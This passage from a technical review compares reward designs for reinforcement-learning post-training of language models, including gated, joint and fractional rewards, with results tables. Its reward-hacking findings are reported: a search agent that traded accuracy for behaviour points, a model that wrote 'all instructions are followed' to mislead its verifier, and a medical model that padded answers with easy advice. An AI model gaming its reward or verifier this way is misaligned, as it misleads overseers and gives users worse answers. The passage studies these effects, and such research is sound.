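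Two of the nine have a conjunctive element. Nash-MTL chooses the update that maximises the product of the objectives' immediate gains, as in Nash bargaining. Because the product covers only the gains from one step, an objective gets no extra protection as its score falls. On both Qwen2.5 models, Nash-MTL's accuracy fell at least 10 points from its peak, as did that of every other established method except one that hardly learned. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which approximates maximising the worst objective, finished with about 44% accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. This was among the best results, but its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method.

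The COVER method keeps the weighted sum. It tracks the covariance between each reward and the update, and raises the reward's weight while this covariance is below a target. With the highest target for accuracy, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5% and its drop from the peak shrank from 14.9 points to 10.1, but the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. A target of 0.15, within the normal range of the covariance, brought no improvement.

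At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, to 74% of the total in the best run. The benefit may therefore come simply from steadily raising the weight on accuracy during training. A run that raised the weight on a fixed schedule would test this. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

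### A search agent that earned points without being right

The strongest case for gates comes from a summed reward that went wrong over a longer run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was the sum of five components: word overlap with the correct answer (F1), a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for using many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed tool calls.

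The share of the model's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training reward was then about 0.50 and 88% of answers were grounded in retrieved text. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Many of Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so it is uncertain exactly how far accuracy fell.

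Verma then changed the reward to

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding bonus − penalties),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The multiplier on the behaviour terms is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer can no longer earn anything for being well grounded.

Verma reports that the model stopped sacrificing accuracy for behaviour points. A later run that removed the gate but kept the rest of the new setup did not collapse, though it performed worse and declined. Training on F1 alone did collapse, with the model making far too many searches, so the secondary rewards were useful once something controlled them. These comparisons are the most direct evidence here that a conjunctive element can help, but Verma describes them in words and gives no scores. The successful agent also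 used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the model's exploration, and training became erratic without it.

The formula gates the penalties along with the bonus, so if the model always gets a question completely wrong, it is never penalized for repeated searches or malformed calls on that question. Verma later advises leaving penalties for invalid or unsafe actions outside the gate, which avoids this problem. Verma also warns that a gate cannot help when the model almost never succeeds, because the secondary rewards then never count.

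Verma also tried four versions of normalising the five components separately, and none beat the gated reward. Two of the runs crashed or ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence about the method. Verma's explanation is still reasonable. Normalising gives every component the same variance, so with five uncorrelated components, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the advantage.

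### When a gated reward takes over again

A gate controls the reward for wrong answers, but a secondary reward can still dominate among answers that pass. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied this in mixed training on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Each task had a primary reward for success and a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model. An answer passed the gate if its primary reward was at least 0.5.

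When the primary reward is graded, a gated secondary reward can reverse its ranking of answers. A story that meets 60% of the judge's criteria passes the gate, so it can earn the full length reward and get a higher advantage than a longer story that meets 90%. By the end of a GDPO run, more than half of the variation in the writing task's secondary scores went against the primary reward's ranking.

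Mathematics has a different difficulty because its primary reward is binary. When all eight answers to a problem are right, they all get the same primary reward. Under GRPO with only that reward, the prompt would contribute no gradient. Adding a length reward keeps the prompt in the update, but which answers become more likely then depends only on their length.

GDPO can penalize a right answer that is very slightly too long more than it penalizes a wrong answer in another group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, and one has a length score 0.01 lower than the other seven, which are tied. GDPO gives that answer −2.47 before the last rescaling. If four answers in a group are instead right with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87. (Leng and colleagues use a different definition of standard deviation from the one above, which puts these numbers slightly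 closer to zero.) By the last 20 steps, all the answers were right in 16% of the mathematics groups in the update.

CONCUR adjusts each gated reward's standardised scores as little as possible to ensure that an answer with a higher primary reward never gets a lower score, and that all answers with the maximum primary reward get the same score. Suppose three passing answers have primary rewards of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and standardised length scores of 0.05, −1.25 and 1.2. The second answer has a higher primary reward than the first but a lower length score, so CONCUR replaces both length scores with their average, −0.6, and leaves the third unchanged.

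The default version, CONCUR-T, always applies both conditions. A variant called CONCUR-A lifts the second condition for a secondary reward that usually agrees with the primary one. The two finished within a point of each other on average. The table compares the default with GDPO on 15 benchmarks:

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Writing | Average of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
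| Qwen3-4B-Base | GDPO | 41.3 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GDPO | 46.6 | 61.6 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | CONCUR-T | 56.4 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | GDPO | 50.2 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | CONCUR-T | 56.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 |

Most of the gain on mathematics comes from removing the length reward's influence among right answers. When a group has both right and wrong answers, CONCUR-T's mathematics scores are those of GDPO without any length reward, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2; when every answer is right, they are all zero. Dropping every gated reward had a similar effect on mathematics, raising the score by more than seven points on each model, but it lowered writing by more than four, while CONCUR improved both.

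The benchmarks do not measure length, however. During training with CONCUR on the smallest model, the average length score of correct mathematics answers fell, so some of the accuracy came from doing worse on length. The writing gains also depend partly on the judge. Leng and colleagues scored the writing benchmarks with the model that had judged writing in training, and the improvement over GDPO was smaller under an independent judge.

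Their comparison includes two methods closer to the conjunctive objectives of earlier sections. GEOMA, which combines an answer's rewards through a product, averaged 0.5 to 1.7 points below GDPO on all three models. MT-GRPO, which shifts training towards the weakest task, averaged 1.2 points below GDPO on both Qwen models but 2.8 points above it on OLMo. Neither method fixed the problem with right answers, so these results do not rule out a benefit from combining either with CONCUR's corrections. GDPO did no better than plain GRPO on two of the three models.

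### Reducing the weight of a reward that is nearly full

A trainer can also keep the sum and shift its weights as training proceeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, standardise each reward as GDPO does and multiply its weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the reward's average in the current batch, scaled so that its maximum is 1, and γ sets the strength of the effect. If the length reward averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, then at γ = 0.75 correctness gets 6.4 times the weight of length.

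No reward depends on another within an answer, so the method is additive at each step, but over a whole run it partly resembles a conjunctive objective. Ignoring the standardisation, it minimises the sum of the rewards' shortfalls (1 − s), each raised to the power 1 + γ. At γ = 0 this is equivalent to maximising the plain sum of the rewards, and as γ grows it approaches maximising only the lowest-scoring reward.

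On mathematics, saturation-aware weighting was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to five points, but in 10 of the 15 more of its answers exceeded the length limit. Each configuration was trained only once. In a separate experiment with two or three runs per method, saturation-aware weighting averaged 49.9% accuracy with 856-token answers, and GDPO averaged 42.6% with 487-token answers. An older adaptive method, SAW, reached 47.4% with answers of almost the same length as those from saturation-aware weighting. That 2.5-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs.

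Unlike a gate, the weighting gives correctness no lasting priority. If correctness rises to 0.95 while the length reward is at 0.6, length gets almost five times the weight of correctness. That suits a developer who wants to improve whichever reward is furthest from its maximum, but a model that still gets a few answers wrong may then learn mainly to shorten its right ones.

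## All requirements or partial credit

A gated reward gives some credit to an answer that meets only the main requirement, but a joint reward gives none. The additive alternative is a fractional reward, which is the share of requirements that the answer meets. Instruction following is a good task for comparing joint and fractional rewards, because one request often contains several instructions about length, format and content. A program or a judge can check each instruction separately, and the trainer can compute either reward from the same results.

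### Requests with many instructions

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared rewarding a response only when it meets every requirement with giving partial credit. Their benchmark has 1,645 conversations, each with criteria written by experts. The average number of criteria per conversation ranges from 6 to 10 depending on the category. They trained Llama 4 Maverick by reinforcement learning and used a fine-tuned copy of the same model to check each criterion. The scores are the percentages of responses that meet all the criteria.

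| Reward in training | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | Developer's standing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Joint | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half joint, half fractional | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The model trained with the joint reward gained 6.7 points, and the one trained with the fractional reward gained 2.2. The difference is about two and a half standard errors if the two models' errors are independent.

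Some of the printed numbers look wrong. The blend's three scores average 52.8, and the printed average of 55.7 would require a score of 64.3 on complex instructions. As printed, the fractional run lost 11 points on complex instructions and gained 13 on instructions from earlier turns, but swapping those two scores would make it much more like the other runs. The blend may therefore have done slightly worse than the fractional reward, but the joint reward has the best average whichever numbers are right.

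He and colleagues suggest that the joint reward did best because it pushes the model to meet every criterion, which is also what the benchmark measures. They add that a fractional reward may be noisier because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria. This second explanation is doubtful, because a joint reward depends on the same verdicts and a single mistake can remove the whole reward.

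Suppose an answer has eight criteria and each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently. A perfect answer then earns the joint reward 43% of the time, and an answer that misses one criterion earns it 5% of the time. The fractional reward averages 0.9 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for each. Under either reward, the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. The fractional reward also distinguishes an answer that misses two criteria from one that misses four, while the joint reward is almost always zero for both.

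Reward hacking could explain part of the gap between joint and fractional rewards. In early runs, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier. He et al. therefore added two criteria to every prompt, one against such remarks and one against answers that stop partway. A response that fails either one loses all of a joint reward but only about a tenth of a fractional one.

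*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares the same two rewards on three smaller models. Programs checked the objective requirements and a language model judged the rest. These are averages over three benchmarks (IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF), in %:

| Model | Full success, untrained | Fractional | Joint | Requirements met, untrained | Fractional | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 67.9 |
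| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The joint reward produced higher scores even on the share of requirements met, which is what the fractional reward maximises, so a match between reward and benchmark can't explain its advantage. However, the difference is negligible for Qwen3-4B, and much of the difference for Llama comes from one benchmark, IFEval, where the joint run scored 76.2% and the fractional run scored 68.2%, below the untrained model's 70.6%.

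The fractional run on Llama was also unstable. Training accuracy dropped sharply while entropy and distance from the starting model rose. The researchers attribute this to the reward's ambiguity, since two answers can earn the same fraction by meeting different requirements. Their method, which assigns credit to the tokens responsible for each requirement, stayed stable with the same fractional reward.

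GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed, since it magnifies small differences in reward. If the answers in a group differ on only one requirement and an unreliable judge scores that requirement, the judge's mistakes cause a large update. Under a joint reward, the same group produces no gradient if all its answers also fail some other requirement.

### A checklist against a single verdict

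In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere (2026) report an advantage for partial credit. They had a language model turn each training prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. A second model, the verifier, answered each question about a response, and the reward was the share of yes answers. They compared this with holistic verification, in which the verifier read the whole response and gave a single yes or no. They did not compare partial credit with a joint reward built from the same checklist answers.

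The starting model, Command R7B, scored 73.9% on IFEval. With a 20-billion-parameter verifier, checklist training raised this to 84.2% and holistic training to 80.8%. With a 120-billion-parameter verifier, checklist training no longer had an advantage, scoring 85.0% to holistic training's 85.6%.

The smaller verifier was poor at judging whole responses. It accepted 48% of the responses that met every rule and 34% of those that did not. On single requirements, it accepted 87% of those met and 28% of those not met. Some of its apparent mistakes on whole responses came from judging content that the rules do not cover. For example, it might reject a list of science fiction books because the list includes *1984*.

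A joint reward could also have used the more accurate verdicts on single requirements. If a prompt has three requirements and the verifier's errors are independent, a reward that requires three yes verdicts would accept 67% of perfect responses and 22% of those that miss one requirement. That gap is 45 points, compared with 14 for the holistic verdict, and it would still be 30 points with six requirements. The benefit that Dash and colleagues found may therefore come from asking the verifier narrower questions rather than from giving partial credit.

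The number of requirements was similar in both experiments, so it does not explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. He and colleagues trained their verifier on human verdicts, while Dash and colleagues used general-purpose models. The final evaluation of the Meta model used a language model as the judge, while that of the Cohere model used fixed rules. Before training, the Meta model already met every criterion in 51% of its responses, and the Cohere model scored 74% on an easier benchmark. Full success was therefore common in both cases, and neither experiment shows what happens when it is rare.

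Checklist quality mattered more than the choice between checklist and holistic verdicts. After 200 steps with the smaller verifier, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it had written before training, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements.

### How many requirements a joint reward can bear

If an answer meets each of m requirements independently with probability q, it meets them all with probability q to the power m. The table shows how often a group of eight answers would then give no useful comparison.

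| q | m | Full success | Groups with no full success | Groups with equal fractional rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 73% | 0.003% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 3.2% | 0.07% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 34% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.8% | 80% | 0.004% |

In the first row, the fractional rewards are equal mainly when all eight answers are perfect, and a joint reward gives no gradient then either. Partial credit therefore has no advantage in sparsity there, and it has only a small one in the two middle rows. The advantage is large in the last row, where a joint reward would give no gradient for four groups in five.

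Half of the groups of eight answers contain a full success when the rate of full success is about 8%, which corresponds to about 7 requirements at q = 0.7 or 23 at q = 0.9. Larger groups allow more requirements. With 64 answers per group, as in the original GRPO experiments, only 16% of groups would lack a full success at q = 0.7 and m = 10.

In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give data on whether successes on different kinds of requirement are independent. They tested models at four levels with rising numbers of requirements, and GPT-4o met every requirement on 22.5%, 10.5%, 6.0% and 7.0% of prompts. At the first level, it met all the rule-checked requirements on 24.5% of prompts and all the model-checked ones on 89.5%. Multiplying these gives 21.9%, the rate expected under independence, which is close to the actual 22.5%. The products at the other levels (12.8%, 5.6% and 5.6%)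 are also fairly close to the actual rates. Successes on the two kinds of requirement were thus nearly independent, though requirements of the same kind may still be related.

Guo and colleagues trained with the fractional reward. Full success at the hardest level rose from 4.5% to 6.5% for a Llama model and to 7.0% for a Qwen model, a gain of only a few prompts. At a rate of 4.5%, a group of eight would have no full success 69% of the time, so a joint reward would work poorly on this sort of task.

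### When easy requirements pay for a missed one

Partial credit has a different weakness when requirements differ in difficulty and importance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical advice, where a checklist may include both the decision to send a patient to hospital and a reminder to drink water. If both carry the same weight, a model can make up the points it loses on the hospital decision by adding easy advice.

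The researchers first measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers and recording the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then put the same criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. Naming an item now lowered the reward by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8, perhaps because most answers already failed the group that included it and so earned no credit from that group.

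Qwen3-4B was trained with several versions of the reward and scored on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each question's own checklist, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing within each group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
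| One score from a judge who reads the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group, all-or-nothing | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about nine of the 28 points of appropriateness lost under the summed objective, without lowering coverage. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only about one point. These results are averages over three runs, so they are stronger evidence than most of the comparisons here.

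Scoring criteria in groups instead of separately helped, but the results do not show that an all-or-nothing rule is necessary, since partial credit within the rewritten groups did just as well. The version with a single group of criteria is the closest to a pure joint reward. In about two thirds of its sets of eight answers, all eight received the same reward. It still matched the other versions on appropriateness but had lower coverage than those with several groups.

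Every trained version scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The rewritten rubric still adds up two to five groups, so extra material still earns reward, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. The effect of summing varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

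### Several problems in one completion

Partial credit has a clearer purpose when the model may run out of tokens. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, put three mathematics problems in one prompt and allowed 8,000 tokens in total for the solutions. They scored each answer separately and divided the number of correct answers by three, whether or not the model reached all three problems. Dividing by the number attempted would let the model raise its reward by skipping hard problems.

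Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid long, compute-heavy rollouts. A prompt with one problem gives no signal about correctness if every attempt hits the length limit before giving an answer. With three problems, an attempt that hits the limit can still receive partial reward. In their example, four attempts all break off before the end, after 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers. The reward is the fraction of problems answered correctly, so subtracting the mean of 1/3 leaves −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, and the update favours the attempt with the most correct answers.

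A joint reward would give all four attempts zero, so an attempt with two correct solutions and an unfinished third would score the same as one with no correct solutions. If another attempt in the group solved all three problems, the two correct solutions in the unfinished attempt would get a negative advantage. Partial credit helps here only if the training software includes truncated attempts in the update, and some software leaves them out.

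As in nested training, averaging the scores keeps the objective additive, but the shared limit makes the problems depend on each other. Suppose extra reasoning raises the chance of solving the first problem from 0.6 to 0.8 but leaves no room for another problem that the model would solve half the time. The expected reward then falls by (0.5 − 0.2)/3, or 0.1. The objective can therefore reward brevity without a length penalty.

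The method used 82.1% fewer tokens per step for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 79.1% fewer for an 8-billion-parameter one, than ordinary GRPO on single problems with a 32,000-token limit. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks, with one problem per prompt, rose from 75.3% before training to 77.7% after it for the smaller model, and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger. Yang and colleagues do not give the accuracy of the 32,000-token GRPO runs, so the method may not reach the same final accuracy with fewer tokens.

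### Credit up to the first mistake

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, used a reward rule that falls between partial credit and all-or-nothing credit. A language model split the reference solution of a hard problem into four questions, the last of which was the original problem. The model being trained answered all four in one completion and received credit only for the answers before its first mistake. If it got only the first, second and fourth right, its rewards were 1, 1, 0 and 0.

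GRPO compared the rewards for each question separately and applied the resulting advantage only to the text of that answer. The second answer was rewarded only if the first two were both correct, and the fourth only if all four were. If the model solves each question independently with probability 0.7, it receives the four rewards 70%, 49%, 34% and 24% of the time. The earlier answers can still give a gradient even when the final problem is too hard.

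Half of the rollouts used this format and the other half attempted the original problem alone. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,024 hard mathematics problems and averaged the results on five benchmarks:

| Credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no subproblems | 40.3% |
| Each subproblem independently | 41.9% |
| Final answer only, with subproblems in the prompt | 43.9% |
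| Up to the first mistake | 44.2% |

Stopping credit at the first mistake scored 2.3 points higher than crediting each answer independently. Jiang and colleagues argue that independent credit can reward a later answer that does not follow from sound earlier steps, such as a lucky guess. But rewarding only the final answer did almost as well as their rule, so most of the gain over ordinary GRPO came from having the subproblems in the prompt. On the AMC competition problems, rewarding only the final answer scored higher than their rule, at 54.8% against 52.4%.

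A drawback of the rule is that one badly written question blocks the credit for everything after it. Accuracy still rose with the number of questions, from 41.8% with two to 42.8% with three and 44.2% with four.

### Moving from partial credit to all or nothing

The calculation by number of requirements suggests starting with partial credit and switching to a joint reward as the model improves. In the 8-billion-parameter run of Yang and colleagues, the average accuracy reward rose from 0.142 in the first 50 steps to 0.509 in the last 50. If that reward is the share of problems solved and successes are independent, the rate of full success rose from 0.3% to 13%, and the share of groups of eight with at least one full success rose from 2% to 68%.

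Partial credit may also be a less accurate guide when near misses are common. Dash and colleagues note that a list of recommended books without the authors' names could earn 0.8 even though it fails the request. They derive a condition under which checklist rewards give a better gradient estimate than a holistic verdict. With five requirements and their smaller verifier's error rates, the condition holds for failed answers that meet at most two requirements but not for those that meet three or four. Meeting the condition guarantees an improvement, but failing it does not show that checklists do harm. The condition also counts a constant bonus for all answers as an error, even though GRPO would subtract that bonus.

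Under GRPO, a fixed blend of the two rewards would make part of this change automatically. In a group with no full success, half the fractional reward gives exactly the same advantages as the whole of it, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Once one answer succeeds fully, the blend moves towards the joint reward, as in this group of four answers with five requirements:

| Requirements met | Fractional | Half and half | Joint |
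|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.34 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.45 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 5 | +1.34 | +1.69 | +1.73 |

The fractional reward makes the near miss more likely, while the other two make it less likely. The blended reward in He et al. did worse than the joint reward, but the model already met every criterion about half the time, so partial credit could add little.

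None of these experiments changed the reward during a run. The closest evidence comes from Motwani and colleagues, who successfully trained on chains of mathematics problems that they lengthened in stages. Their result supports adding requirements as the model improves, so that it fully succeeds often enough to learn without partial credit.
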